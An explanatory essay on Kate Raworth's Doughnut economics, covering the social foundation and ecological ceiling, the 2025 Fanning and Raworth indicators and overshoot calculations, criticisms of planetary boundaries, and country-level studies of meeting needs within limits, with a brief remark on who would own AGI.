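# Doughnut economics as a guide for national policy and for the transition to advanced AI

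## What is the Doughnut?

Doughnut economics is an approach to economic policy that the British economist Kate Raworth has developed since 2011. Its central claim is that an economy succeeds when it meets everyone's essential needs without damaging the natural systems on which life depends. Most governments judge their economies largely by gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and aim to increase it. Raworth drew her alternative goal as two rings, one inside the other, and the approach is named after the diagram's resemblance to a ring doughnut.

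### The two rings

The inner ring is the social foundation, a set of minimum standards in areas such as food, health, income and political voice. People who fall below a standard are in the doughnut's hole. The outer ring is the ecological ceiling, a set of limits on human pressure on the planet. The goal is the band between the rings, where everybody has enough and the planet's main systems stay stable. An economy can miss this goal through shortfall, overshoot or, like the world as a whole, both. Shortfall is the share of people below a minimum social standard, and overshoot is the percentage by which a pressure on the planet exceeds its limit.

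The current version of the diagram comes from *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025). Its social foundation has twelve dimensions: food, health, education, income and work, water and sanitation, energy, connectivity (public transport and internet access), housing, equality, social cohesion, political voice, and peace and justice. Its ecological ceiling has nine: climate change, ocean acidification, chemical pollution, nutrient pollution (chiefly from fertiliser), air pollution, freshwater disruption, land conversion, biodiversity breakdown and ozone-layer depletion.

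Each of the twenty-one dimensions counts separately. Fanning and Raworth report medians to summarize the trend, but the goal is no shortfall and no overshoot in any dimension, so a country cannot offset polluted rivers with excellent schools. This is a form of strong sustainability, the view that a gain in one dimension cannot make up for a failure in another. Under the rival view, weak sustainability, a country may run down its forests or fish stocks if it builds up enough machinery, skill or other wealth to compensate. Anyone who holds the weak view will think the Doughnut too rigid, regardless of the data.

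The diagram also doesn't quantify the link between its two rings. It doesn't show how much energy or fertiliser it would take to end hunger, or whether ending hunger would push the world further past a limit. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge this as a disadvantage, but accept it because a ring that counts people instead of tonnes or joules can include needs that don't obviously require materials or energy, such as a say in government or a friend to rely on in a crisis.

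### From planetary boundaries to the Doughnut

The outer ring, the older of the two, comes from *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), a paper by 29 researchers. The paper starts from the observation that the Earth's environment has been unusually stable for about 10,000 years, a period geologists call the Holocene, and that every human civilisation arose in that time. The researchers identified nine processes that keep the environment stable. For most of these they chose something measurable, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and proposed a value that humanity should not pass. They called these values planetary boundaries.

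Rockström and colleagues set the carbon dioxide boundary using evidence from the distant past, which suggested that the large polar ice sheets become unsafe somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. They chose 350, the cautious end of the range, though the actual level in 2009 was already 387. They acknowledged that setting a boundary means using the science to judge how much risk to run. They put numbers on seven of the nine boundaries and described some of those numbers as first best guesses. In 2009 they judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and interference with the nitrogen cycle. By September 2025 it had crossed seven, most recently ocean acidification, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025). Fanning and Raworth count at least six because their data end in 2022, when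 ocean acidification was still just within its boundary.

The nine boundaries don't cover how people live, so a world could respect all of them while half its population went hungry. Raworth saw this gap in 2011, when she was a researcher at the charity Oxfam, and sketched a second set of boundaries inside the first. In *Taking Doughnut Economics from idea to action* (2020), on Duncan Green's Oxfam blog, she recalls nervously showing the sketch at a workshop on planetary boundaries. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, one of the 29, told her that it was the diagram they had been missing, and that "it's not a circle, it's a doughnut".

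The first published version was a discussion paper, Oxfam's *A Safe and Just Space for Humanity*, which came out before the United Nations' Rio+20 conference on sustainable development in June 2012. Raworth based the social ring on the concerns that governments had raised most in their submissions to the conference. Live Better Magazine's *Living in the Donut* lists all eleven: food, water, energy, health care, education, jobs, income, a political voice, equality between women and men, fairness across society, and resilience to shocks. The current list omits resilience to shocks, merges some pairs, and adds housing, connectivity, social cohesion, and peace and justice.

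Natural scientists proposed the outer ring, while the inner one rests on what governments have said they care about. *What is the Doughnut?*, from Doughnut Economics Action Lab, explains that today's twelve social dimensions derive from the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members agreed in 2015. The social foundation therefore has some political standing, since almost every state has signed up to its contents, but it does not amount to a theory of what people need. Its derivation may also be slightly circular, because Raworth reports that people inside the 2015 negotiations told her the Doughnut was on the table as they settled the final text.

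### Seven ways of thinking

A goal is not yet an economics. That came with the book, Raworth (2017), in *Doughnut Economics*, which asks what way of thinking would give humanity its best chance of getting between the rings. Raworth argues that a handful of pictures have shaped how people understand the economy, including people who never studied it. Her main example is the Circular Flow, which Paul Samuelson printed in his 1948 textbook and which shows income running round the economy like water through pipes, with no place for nature. Her remedy is to draw new pictures, and each of the book's seven chapters offers a replacement for an old one:

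1. Change the goal: aim to meet everyone's needs within the planet's means, and stop treating a rising GDP as the measure of success.
2. See the big picture: treat the economy as a part of society and of nature, in which households, the state and shared resources do economic work alongside markets.
3. Nurture human nature: give up the selfish calculator of the textbooks as a model of a person, because people also cooperate, and because the model tends to make its students more selfish.
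4. Get savvy with systems: expect feedback loops, bubbles and tipping points where older theory expects a market to settle into balance.
5. Design to distribute: build economies that spread wealth as they create it, without waiting for growth to even things out.
6. Create to regenerate: build industries that reuse materials and restore nature, without waiting for growth to pay for a clean-up.
7. Be agnostic about growth: build economies in which people thrive whether or not GDP rises.

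The last of these puts Raworth close to post-growth economics, a family of views holding that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. It includes advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to deliberately reduce their use of energy and materials, and advocates of a "well-being economy", who mostly want governments to pursue other goals and accept whatever happens to GDP.

Raworth's most distinctive idea is design, which the fifth and sixth ways share. She uses it to argue against the Kuznets curve. In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets looked at patchy figures for the United States, Britain and Germany and thought he saw inequality rise and then fall as economies grew. Later economists drew the same curve for pollution. A government that took the curve as a law would pursue growth now and expect fairness and clean air afterwards. In an article for the World Economic Forum,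 *Meet the doughnut* (2017), Raworth points out that Kuznets described his conclusion as 5 per cent evidence and 95 per cent speculation. In her view, inequality and pollution persist because people have set up companies, property and industry in ways that produce them.

Raworth calls an economy distributive by design when many people own the sources of wealth from the start, so that less depends on taxing a few owners later. *What Doughnut Economics means for business*, by Sahan, Sanz Ruiz and colleagues, includes the case of Amul, an Indian dairy company owned by the small-scale farmers who supply its milk. The farmers share in the profits, and the company's buying practices suit their needs. Raworth would extend the principle from companies to land, knowledge, technology and the creation of money. In 2017 she was already asking "who will own the robots, and why should it be that way?"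 She suggested that the public purse should get a share of the rewards from automation, since public money paid for much of the research behind it.

That question matters more as machines become more capable. It would matter most with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Most households live on wages. If machines could do most of the work that earns those wages, who gets an income would depend heavily on who owns the machines.

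"Regenerative by design" is the ecological counterpart. Most industry extracts materials, makes products from them and leaves buyers to throw the products away. A regenerative industry keeps materials in use and works within natural cycles. Sahan and colleagues cite Fairphone, which makes modular phones so that owners can replace a worn part and keep the rest.

Both examples illustrate an idea but do not test it. Sahan and colleagues say that companies like Amul would not yet claim to be fully regenerative and distributive, and that it is hard to know what would have happened under a different design. A farmer-owned dairy may pay farmers well because they own it, or because of its founders and the local market. Kuznets's curve is not a law, but it does not follow that redesign works better than the taxes, transfers and pollution rules that governments already use.

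### A goal, a set of indicators and a programme

Three different things go by the name of the Doughnut or Doughnut economics, and each could fail while the others held up.

In one sense, the Doughnut is a picture of a goal. It expresses the value judgement that nobody should go without essentials, that humanity should not wreck the planet's life-supporting systems, and that neither aim may be traded for the other. People can reject this judgement but cannot refute it with data. Raworth presents her pictures as frames to choose for their usefulness, and denies that there is a correct one to discover.

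The Doughnut also has indicators, 35 in the 2025 version, that measure what the picture shows. They are open to ordinary scientific criticism, since a threshold may be arbitrary or a statistic may measure the wrong thing. Correcting these flaws would not change the goal.

The programme is the proposal to redesign economies by changing who owns companies, how they are financed and how far a country depends on growth. Someone could accept the goal and all the indicators and still think that a carbon tax, cheap clean energy and an ordinary welfare state would achieve the goal sooner.

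Raworth's own organisation uses the term in more than one of these senses. She and the economist Carlota Sanz founded Doughnut Economics Action Lab (DEAL) in July 2019 to put the book into practice. DEAL's *About Doughnut Economics* describes it as a way of thinking and explicitly not a set of policies and institutions. Raworth likewise declines in the book to prescribe policies for a future that nobody can foresee. DEAL's *About DEAL* uses the term for the aim of creating economies that are regenerative and distributive by design. DEAL does no measuring in its work with companies. Sahan and colleagues explain that it sets no targets, builds no indicators, and looks only at a firm's purpose, networks, governance, ownership and finance. DEAL lets anyone adapt its materials under an open licence, but it has trademarked "Doughnut Economics" and set rules for its use, largely to keep businesses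 from using the name for greenwashing.

The distinction matters most when an argument moves from one sense to another. Fanning and Raworth observe that world GDP more than doubled between 2000 and 2022 while social shortfall fell modestly and ecological overshoot got worse, and they conclude that nations should overcome their dependence on growth. This argument moves from the indicators to the programme, and it relies on the causal claim that a different kind of economy would have done better, which the indicators alone cannot establish.

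Raworth has mixed views of the book's reception. She began writing it in 2014 to change what universities teach economists, and she thinks it has largely failed to do that. In *The soft body of the turtle* (Raworth and Lent, 2026), a conversation in The Ecologist, she says that mainstream economics has changed little, and that students who read the book before university write to tell her that their courses still teach ideas she called out of date. She also recalls a young professor in Belgium who told her he would love to teach her ideas but had to be careful because he was hoping for tenure. The anecdote supports her case, but some economists may have read the book and simply disagree with it.

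The interest from everywhere else surprised Raworth. Lawyers, health researchers, civil engineers and even fashion departments took up the diagram, as did schoolteachers, architects and town councillors. She counts more than 50 towns, cities and districts whose local governments have put Doughnut economics at the heart of their policies. This count, which comes from the model's own author, is good evidence that people find the diagram useful, but not that the programme works. Raworth is fairly blunt about the limits. She does not expect any town to get all the way into the Doughnut by itself, because each town sits inside a nation and a global financial system.

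## How is the Doughnut measured, and what does it show for the world?

Raworth's Doughnuts of 2012 and 2017 each showed the world at a single point in time. The 2025 version by Fanning and Raworth is the first to track changes over time, with yearly data from 2000 to 2022 for 30 of its 35 indicators. It can therefore show whether the world is getting closer to the space between the rings. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, where Raworth teaches, describes it as a "report card" for humanity and promises an update every year.

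Twenty-two of the indicators are social and thirteen are ecological, with at most two for any dimension. Fanning and Raworth searched hundreds of candidates in public databases for social indicators that count the worst-off rather than average everyone, have an officially recognised minimum, and are already tracked by the UN for its Sustainable Development Goals. Few indicators meet all these criteria, and Fanning and Raworth accept that their selection is open to debate. They took nearly all the ecological indicators and limits from a 2023 update of the planetary boundaries. The typical social indicator covers 151 countries, home to about 90 per cent of the world's people.

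### Converting the data to percentages

On the social side, shortfall is simply a share of people. In 2021–22, 8 per cent of people had no electricity, so the shortfall for that indicator was 8 per cent, down from 21 per cent twenty years earlier.

Ecological indicators come in parts per million, tonnes and square kilometres. To put them on one scale, Fanning and Raworth measure how far the current value lies beyond the boundary, and divide that by the distance between the boundary and the pre-industrial level:

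overshoot = (current value − boundary) / (boundary − pre-industrial level)

For carbon dioxide in 2021–22, in parts per million, this gives:

(416 − 350) / (350 − 280) = 66 / 70 = 94%

People had added almost twice the safe allowance of 70 parts per million. A value on the boundary scores zero, and the pre-industrial level scores −100 per cent. Fanning and Raworth reverse the formula for forest area, ozone and ocean chemistry, where a lower number means more damage.

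Subtracting the pre-industrial level has a large effect on the overshoot figure. A concentration of 416 is only 19 per cent higher than 350, so "94 per cent overshoot" does not mean that the air holds nearly twice the safe amount of carbon dioxide. Subtracting the 280 is reasonable, since that carbon dioxide was there before industry and the question is how much people have added. But it magnifies changes. Between 2000–01 and 2021–22 the concentration rose by about an eighth, while the overshoot more than tripled, from 28 to 94 per cent.

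Overshoot also has no upper limit, while shortfall cannot exceed 100 per cent. Fanning and Raworth warn that the two percentages are not comparable, so 35 per cent shortfall and 96 per cent overshoot do not necessarily mean that the world is doing worse on environmental limits than on social needs.

### What changed between 2000 and 2022

Median shortfall fell from 47 to 35 per cent of humanity. Median overshoot rose from 75 to 96 per cent. World GDP more than doubled over the same years. The individual indicators vary a good deal more than this suggests, as a selection from Fanning and Raworth's results shows:

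| Indicator | 2000–01 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| **Social shortfall (% of people)** | | |
| Not using the internet | 93 | 37 |
| Without safe sanitation | 66 | 42 |
| Below the societal poverty line | 85 | 73 |
| Without safe drinking water | 39 | 37 |
| Short of food, moderately or severely (from 2015) | 23 | 29 |
| Living under an autocratic government | 46 | 71 |
| **Ecological overshoot (%; negative means within the boundary)** | | |
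| Carbon dioxide | 28 | 94 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 116 | 212 |
| Phosphorus fertiliser | 123 | 273 |
| Loss of forest | 55 | 61 |
| Ocean acidification | −34 | −6 |
| Ozone-layer depletion | −50 | −53 |

The big social gains were in internet access, health services, child survival, sanitation and clean household fuels. Access to safe drinking water, youth unemployment and perceived corruption hardly changed. Nine of the ten ecological indicators with yearly data got worse, while the ozone layer has been roughly stable. Rich countries cause far more than their share of the overshoot, and poor countries suffer most of the shortfall.

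The choice of threshold can change whether a problem appears to be growing or shrinking, as well as how large it appears. Fanning and Raworth use two indicators for food. The share of people who are undernourished fell slightly, from 13 to 10 per cent, while the share who are at least moderately short of food rose. Someone could therefore report either progress or failure on hunger by choosing only one of them.

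The medians also need careful interpretation. The ecological median is the seventh of thirteen indicators, ranked from lowest to highest. In the 2021–22 figures, that is carbon dioxide, at 94 per cent, and the next highest is radiative forcing (the extra heat that human activity traps in the atmosphere), at 183 per cent. Dropping one of the six lower indicators would raise the median from 94 to about 139 per cent.

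The social indicators are closer together, so their median is more robust. But the middle indicator is the Gender Inequality Index, which scores the gap between women and men and doesn't count people. Fanning and Raworth translate the 35 per cent into "around 3 billion people", but that figure doesn't correspond to any actual group of people.

The share of people who lack a basic need can also fall while the number rises. The share without safe drinking water fell by two percentage points, which Fanning and Raworth mark as an improvement. Meanwhile the world's population grew from about 6.2 to 8 billion, so the number of people without safe water rose from roughly 2.4 billion to 2.9 billion.

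### What "five times faster" means

Fanning and Raworth's best-known result is that progress on the social foundation would have to speed up fivefold to meet everyone's needs by 2030. To get this figure, they fitted a straight line to each indicator's yearly values by ordinary least squares and took its slope, in percentage points a year, as the historical trend. They then divided the 2022 shortfall by eight, the number of years left until 2030, to find the pace that would bring it to zero.

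Societal poverty, for example, means living on less than $15 a day or half the country's median income, whichever is higher. In 2021–22, 73 per cent of humanity was poor by this measure, and the share had been falling by 0.6 percentage points a year. To reach zero by 2030, it would have to fall by 9.1 points a year, about fifteen times as fast.

Poverty is further behind the required pace than most indicators. Illiteracy is more typical. It stood at 16 per cent and was falling by 0.4 points a year, when it would need to fall by 2. Health coverage, electricity and internet access would only have to improve 25 to 80 per cent faster. The median improving indicator would have to improve 4.9 times as fast, which is where the "fivefold" figure comes from. That median excludes food insecurity and autocracy because they have been getting worse, so no multiple of their trend would bring them to zero.

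This number depends heavily on the deadline. Governments promised to meet the Sustainable Development Goals by 2030, so it is a fair test of that promise, but a poor guide to how badly the world is doing in general. Fanning and Raworth set a 2050 deadline for the ecological side. If the social side had the same 28 years, every required rate would fall in proportion, and the median indicator would need to improve only about 1.4 times as fast as it has. Assuming straight-line progress is also a simplification, because connecting the last 8 per cent of people to electricity, many of them in remote places, may be much harder than connecting the 8 per cent before them.

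Ecological overshoot has been growing by a median of 3.9 points a year and would have to shrink by 6.9 points a year to disappear by 2050. The concentration of carbon dioxide would have to fall by about 2.4 parts per million every year, slightly faster than it has been rising. Fanning and Raworth call such a path very unlikely and say it may be physically impossible for some indicators, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and extinction rates respond slowly.

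### Six boundaries or seven?

*Planetary Health Check 2025*, an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025), counts seven crossed boundaries, while Fanning and Raworth count at least six. The counts differ on ocean acidification because the threshold for that boundary changed, not because the ocean crossed it after Fanning and Raworth's data end in 2022.

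When seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it loses some of the carbonate that corals and shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells. Scientists track this with the saturation state of aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate found in those skeletons and shells. Building them gets harder as the saturation state falls. Scientists set the boundary at 80 per cent of the pre-industrial value, which they have to reconstruct because nobody measured it at the time.

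Fanning and Raworth used a pre-industrial value of 3.44, which puts the boundary at 2.75. Their figure for 2021–22 was 2.80, just on the safe side. Sakschewski and colleagues used newer model simulations, which put the pre-industrial value at 3.57 and raised the boundary to 2.86. Their observed figure for 2024 was 2.84, just on the unsafe side. Both figures are safe under the old boundary and unsafe under the new one.

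Sakschewski and colleagues point to an independent study that also found the boundary crossed, so the revision isn't just one team's finding. But a revision can raise the count of crossed boundaries without any change in the sea, so the biological evidence is more informative. Pteropods, tiny drifting snails that many other animals eat, already have damaged shells in cold waters.

Seven of the nine planetary boundaries were still crossed in 2026, and all seven are now further beyond their limits than ever before, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026). Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that carbon dioxide has reached 426 parts per million. By Fanning and Raworth's formula, that is an overshoot of 109 per cent.

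### Weak points in the indicators

Five of the social indicators count everyone who lives in a country that fails a national threshold, rather than counting deprived people individually. The failing conditions are child mortality above 25 deaths per 1,000 births, weak health coverage, high income inequality, autocratic government, and a homicide rate of 5 or more per 100,000 people.

If child mortality in India fell from 26 to 24 per 1,000, the real improvement would be small, but some 1.4 billion people would leave the shortfall at once and the world figure would drop by about 18 percentage points. Something similar already happens in the richest fifth of countries, where 32 per cent of people counted as in shortfall on homicide in 2017. Only the Bahamas and the United States were over the threshold, and the figure is so high because it includes every American. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge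 that the homicide threshold has no official standing.

The method makes sense for autocracy, since an autocratic government rules over everyone in the country. It works badly for child mortality, because it counts rich families in a poor country as part of the shortfall and leaves out a family in a safer country who could not get a doctor in time. This affects the headline results, because child survival and health coverage are among the five largest improvements and autocracy is the largest deterioration. Some of these indicators also change in jumps, which a straight line describes badly. The fitted line accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in internet access but only 58 per cent in autocracy.

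Fanning and Raworth found no global statistic for racial inequality, one of the 22 social indicators, so they marked the gap with a grey wedge in the diagram. That is better than dropping the subject, but a country could still treat a minority very badly without affecting its equality score. Three ecological indicators (river flows, extinctions and airborne particles) have a current value but no trend.

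Chemical pollution has the largest overshoot, 3,174 per cent, but that figure is also the least certain. The official planetary boundary allows no release of synthetic chemicals without adequate safety testing, but nobody has measured how much industry releases untested. Fanning and Raworth therefore set their own boundary, which limits production of hazardous chemicals to 5 per cent of all the chemicals the world made in 2000. With a 50 per cent limit, the overshoot would be about 227 per cent. Production has doubled since 2000, regardless of the limit chosen.

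The diagram can mislead. The length of each wedge is proportional to its value, but readers tend to judge by area, and a wedge twice as long covers about four times the area. Small changes can therefore look large. Very large values look smaller than they are, because the wedges for chemicals and extinctions run off the edge of the chart. Fanning and Raworth accept this criticism and print bar charts beside the rings. Doughnut Economics Action Lab publishes an "unrolled" version, which also shows how close the world is to the boundaries it hasn't yet crossed.

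Fanning and Raworth fitted each trend separately and didn't analyse how the indicators affect one another, so their analysis, like the diagram, doesn't show how the two rings are linked. The contrast between a doubled GDP and a "modest" social improvement is also slightly unfair, since GDP can double repeatedly but a shortfall of 47 per cent can't fall by more than 47 points.

Defenders of growth can point out that sanitation, clean fuel and internet connections cost money, and that the world bought a lot of them in these two decades. Their opponents can reply that drinking water and corruption barely improved while the world economy doubled. Both sides are using the same figures, which can't show who is right without an estimate of how the world would have fared with less growth.

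### The dispute over planetary boundaries

The Doughnut's outer ring can be no more reliable than the planetary boundaries framework it is based on. Fanning and Raworth leave the debate over that framework to others, but accept that any flaws in it could affect their results.

Many critics doubt that most of the boundaries exist in nature. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, argued that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. An ice sheet may collapse once the world warms past a certain point, but nobody has found a number of extinctions, or a quantity of fertiliser, at which the whole Earth system tips into a different state. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued something similar about biodiversity in 2018. They also worried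 that a boundary could encourage people to think destruction is harmless until they reach it.

The usual reply is that a boundary is meant to mark rising risk, not a point of sudden collapse. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 update, compares crossing one to having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but does not guarantee one. Sakschewski and colleagues therefore draw two lines for most processes. For carbon dioxide, a zone of increasing risk begins at 350 parts per million and a high-risk zone at 450.

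This is a good answer to the charge of bad science. But if risk climbs gradually, the exact position of the line is partly a matter of choice, and how far the world has gone past the lines matters much more than whether it has crossed six or seven of them. Sakschewski and colleagues admit that they cannot yet describe precisely how the risk rises between the two lines.

Another objection is that global limits suit some pollutants better than others. A global limit makes sense for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, but fertiliser does most of its harm nearby. Parts of Asia and Europe use far more nitrogen than their rivers and soils can take, while farmland in sub-Saharan Africa is short of nutrients, and a global total hides both facts. A government that took the nitrogen wedge to mean that fertiliser should be cut everywhere would make hunger worse in places that need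 more fertiliser.

The oddest indicator is the one for air pollution, which measures the difference in airborne particles between the northern and southern hemispheres. If both became equally polluted, it would fall to zero, its best possible score. The world is comfortably within this boundary, but that does not mean the air is safe to breathe. The Potsdam researchers warn that global progress on particles can hide regions where pollution is still unsafe. They have begun to map several boundaries region by region, and they propose to measure the fertiliser left over after harvest instead of the amount that farmers apply, because the surplus causes the pollution. The Doughnut does not yet include either improvement.

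Setting a boundary also involves a value judgement about how much risk to run, and science can't prove that the conditions of the Holocene are the right standard. Defenders concede most of this, but they argue that no other conditions are known to support farming and cities, so leaving them without a very good reason would be reckless. An economist might answer that there sometimes is a good reason, since nitrogen fertiliser feeds billions of people, and would want to weigh the benefits of crossing a boundary against the harm. The framework has no place for that calculation, and the Doughnut's commitment to strong sustainability deliberately rules it out.

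Finally, researchers keep revising the boundaries, and not always in the more alarming direction. The ocean boundary became stricter in 2025, but the two freshwater boundaries became looser. The share of land where people may safely disturb river flows rose from 10.2 to 12.9 per cent, and the share for soil moisture rose from 11.1 to 12.4 per cent. The current measurements also differ between assessments. Fanning and Raworth put nitrogen overshoot at 212 per cent, while the Potsdam figures for 2025 imply about 166 per cent.

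None of these revisions changes the direction of a trend. The concentration of carbon dioxide and the use of nitrogen and phosphorus are rising, whether the carbon dioxide boundary is 350 or 400 parts per million. These trends are therefore the most reliable part of the ecological results. The exact percentages are much less certain. If a government tied a law or a budget to one of them, a new estimate of conditions in 1750 could put the government in breach.

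## Has any country met its people's needs within ecological limits?

No country has met its people's needs within ecological limits since at least 1992, according to the two largest studies of the question, which each covered about 150 nations. The researchers had to decide what share of the planet's limits to assign to each nation, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

### From a global boundary to a national share

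A planetary boundary applies to the whole Earth, so researchers must work out a country's share of it before they can judge that country's performance. This is called downscaling. In *A good life for all within planetary boundaries*, O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues (2018) downscaled the boundary for carbon dioxide in three steps.

They first had to set a carbon budget. The world had already passed the boundary, a carbon dioxide concentration of 350 parts per million, which left no emissions to divide among countries, so they used the Paris Agreement's 2 °C goal instead. For a 66 per cent chance of meeting that goal, people could emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2100.

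Next they divided the budget equally among the 7 billion people alive in 2011, and spread each person's share evenly over the years:

1,000 billion tonnes / 7 billion people / 89 years ≈ 1.6 tonnes per person per year

Finally, they compared this share with each country's footprint, the pressure from everything its residents consume, including imports. For example, emissions from making steel in China for a car sold in Britain count as British. Using the same data, Hickel (2018), in *Is it possible to achieve a good life for all within planetary boundaries?*, puts the United Kingdom's footprint at 12.1 tonnes per person, or 7.5 times its share, and Bangladesh's at 0.4 tonnes, about a quarter of its share.

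The 1.6 tonnes is a yardstick, not a target for any particular year, since no country could cut its emissions by seven-eighths immediately. It is also fairly generous. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the figure would be lower with population growth, delays in cutting emissions or a stricter temperature goal.

### Other ways to share

O'Neill and colleagues chose equal shares to find out what quality of life everyone could have if the world divided its resources equally. They don't claim that this is the fairest way to assign duties to countries. The European Environment Agency's *Is Europe living within the limits of our planet?* (2020), a joint project with the Swiss environment office, tried five rules for dividing the global limit, and each gave its group of 33 European countries a different share. The last column below shows the result for nitrogen pollution under each rule, calculated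 from the agency's finding that Europe exceeds its limit by a factor of 3.3 if its share is 7.3 per cent.

| Rule | Reasoning | Europe's share of the global limit (median) | Europe's nitrogen losses as a multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Countries start from what they already use | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| Equality | Everyone has the same right to resources | 8.1% | 3.0 |
| Needs | People need different amounts, for example because of age or location | 7.3% | 3.3 |
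| Capability | Richer countries can afford to do more | 6.2% | 3.9 |
| Right to development | Poorer countries need room to catch up | 4.1% | 5.9 |

Europe is over its nitrogen limit under every rule, but the size of the excess varies threefold depending on the rule. A country closer to its limit could pass under one rule and fail under another.

The rules also differ in how they treat the past. An annual share ignores everything a country emitted before the year in question, which favours countries that industrialised early. Fanning, O’Neill and colleagues (2022), in *The Social Shortfall and Ecological Overshoot of Nations*, therefore counted carbon dioxide from 1850 onwards. People had emitted 770 billion tonnes by 1988, when the air reached 350 parts per million, and Fanning and colleagues treated that amount as the safe budget for all time:

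a country's fair share = 770 billion tonnes × (its average population, 1850–2015 / the world's average population, 1850–2015)

Although this budget is smaller than the one for 2 °C, about 50 per cent of countries were within their cumulative share of it in 2015, compared with 34 per cent within the annual share of 1.6 tonnes a person in the earlier study. This is probably because many countries now emit more than that each year but emitted very little for most of the period since 1850.

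### The 2018 results

O'Neill and colleagues used data mostly from 2011 and left out countries with fewer than a million people. They compared each country with seven ecological limits and eleven social thresholds. Five of the limits covered carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water, and the plant growth that people harvest or destroy. The other two, the ecological footprint and the material footprint, are broader measures that are not planetary boundaries. The ecological footprint converts consumption into an area of land and sea, and the material footprint counts tonnes of raw materials.

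The social thresholds were minimum standards for each country as a whole. A country met the threshold for nutrition if it had 2,700 kilocalories of food per person per day, for income if 95 per cent of people lived on more than $1.90 a day, and for life satisfaction if people rated their lives at 6.5 out of 10 on average. The other thresholds covered healthy life expectancy, sanitation, electricity, secondary schooling, social support, democracy, income equality and employment.

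Sixteen countries stayed within all seven limits, and three (Austria, Germany and the Netherlands) passed all eleven social thresholds. No country did both, or came close. Hickel notes that the countries within every limit passed at most three social thresholds, and those that passed every threshold exceeded at least five limits. The United States passed nine thresholds and exceeded all seven limits. Sri Lanka passed three thresholds and exceeded no limits.

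### Which countries came closest?

On a simple count, Vietnam performed best, passing six social thresholds and exceeding only one ecological limit, the one for carbon dioxide. It fell short on life satisfaction, sanitation, equality and democracy, and had no data for schooling.

A count of passes and failures can mislead, though. Hickel points out that a country just 1 per cent short of every social threshold would score zero out of eleven. Gucciardi and Luzzati (2024) make the same criticism.

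Hickel instead measured how far countries fell short of the social thresholds and overshot the ecological limits. Costa Rica was the most efficient of the countries that did well socially, with an average shortfall of 4 per cent and an average overshoot of 33 per cent. Among countries within every ecological limit, Moldova had the smallest average social shortfall, at 10 per cent. The shortfalls are measured on a scale where the world's lowest score is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so they are not shares of people.

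Hickel didn't let a good score on one indicator offset a bad one on another, but an average can still hide a serious failure. A country that exceeded only one of the seven limits, by 231 per cent, would have the same average overshoot as a country that exceeded all seven by 33 per cent each. Costa Rica also came closest in the 2022 study, but it exceeded three of the six limits, according to the University of Leeds' *Nations are overusing natural resources faster than they are meeting basic human needs*.

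Green House Think Tank's *Can We Thrive Without Overheating the Planet?* puts Costa Rica and Uruguay closest to meeting their people's needs within ecological limits. It compares 82 countries in 2017 on ten basic needs and only one ecological limit, a carbon budget that is larger for countries with low past emissions. Eighteen countries met all ten needs, but each exceeded its budget by at least 6 tonnes per person. Costa Rica and Uruguay stayed within their budgets but fell slightly short on education and social support. Costa Rica also missed the standard for environmental health, which covers air quality, water pollution and heavy metals.

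Some of Costa Rica's and Uruguay's success would be hard to copy. Both countries have plenty of water for hydropower, relatively few people for their size and little heavy industry. Costa Rica has also had no army to pay for since 1949. Other parts look easier, such as Costa Rica's universal health care and Uruguay's wind farms. Uruguay had almost no wind power around 2010 but generated 5.48 terawatt-hours from it in 2020, after the state power company promised private firms a fixed price for renewable electricity.

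### Trends since 1992

Data from a single year can't show whether a country is moving towards the Doughnut, so Fanning and colleagues tracked 148 countries from 1992 to 2015. They used eleven social indicators and six ecological ones, leaving out fresh water because it lacked yearly data. By the end, the average country met about one more social threshold and exceeded about one more ecological limit than at the start. The table shows some of their results.

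| Indicator | 1992 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries passing the social threshold (%)** | | |
| Life expectancy | 18 | 47 |
| Secondary education | 16 | 42 |
| Nutrition | 40 | 64 |
| Access to electricity | 47 | 60 |
| Income above $5.50 a day | 29 | 33 |
| Democratic quality | 29 | 28 |
| Income equality | 21 | 15 |
| **Countries within the ecological limit (%)** | | |
| Carbon dioxide (cumulative) | 68 | 50 |
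| Material footprint | 61 | 47 |
| Ecological footprint | 51 | 34 |
| Nitrogen | 45 | 38 |
| Phosphorus | 47 | 44 |

Rich countries gained very little socially from their extra consumption. Among those that started with low shortfall and high overshoot, average overshoot rose from 3.0 to 3.5 times beyond their fair shares, while average social shortfall fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 per cent. The countries with the worst social performance gained much more. Their average shortfall fell from 43 to 33 per cent, as their overshoot rose from 6 to 19 per cent.

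Part of the ecological decline comes from how it is measured. As the world's population grew, each person's share shrank. The limit for raw materials fell from 9.1 to 6.9 tonnes per person a year, so a country that used a steady 8 tonnes per person went from under the limit to over it. The carbon measure can hardly improve because it includes past emissions. Once a country has used up its share, it remains over the limit however fast it cuts emissions, unless it removes carbon dioxide from the air.

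The choice of threshold also affects the social results. O’Neill and colleagues found that 68 per cent of countries met the income threshold with a poverty line of $1.90 a day. Fanning and colleagues thought that line too low and raised it to $5.50, and only 33 per cent of countries met the threshold in 2015.

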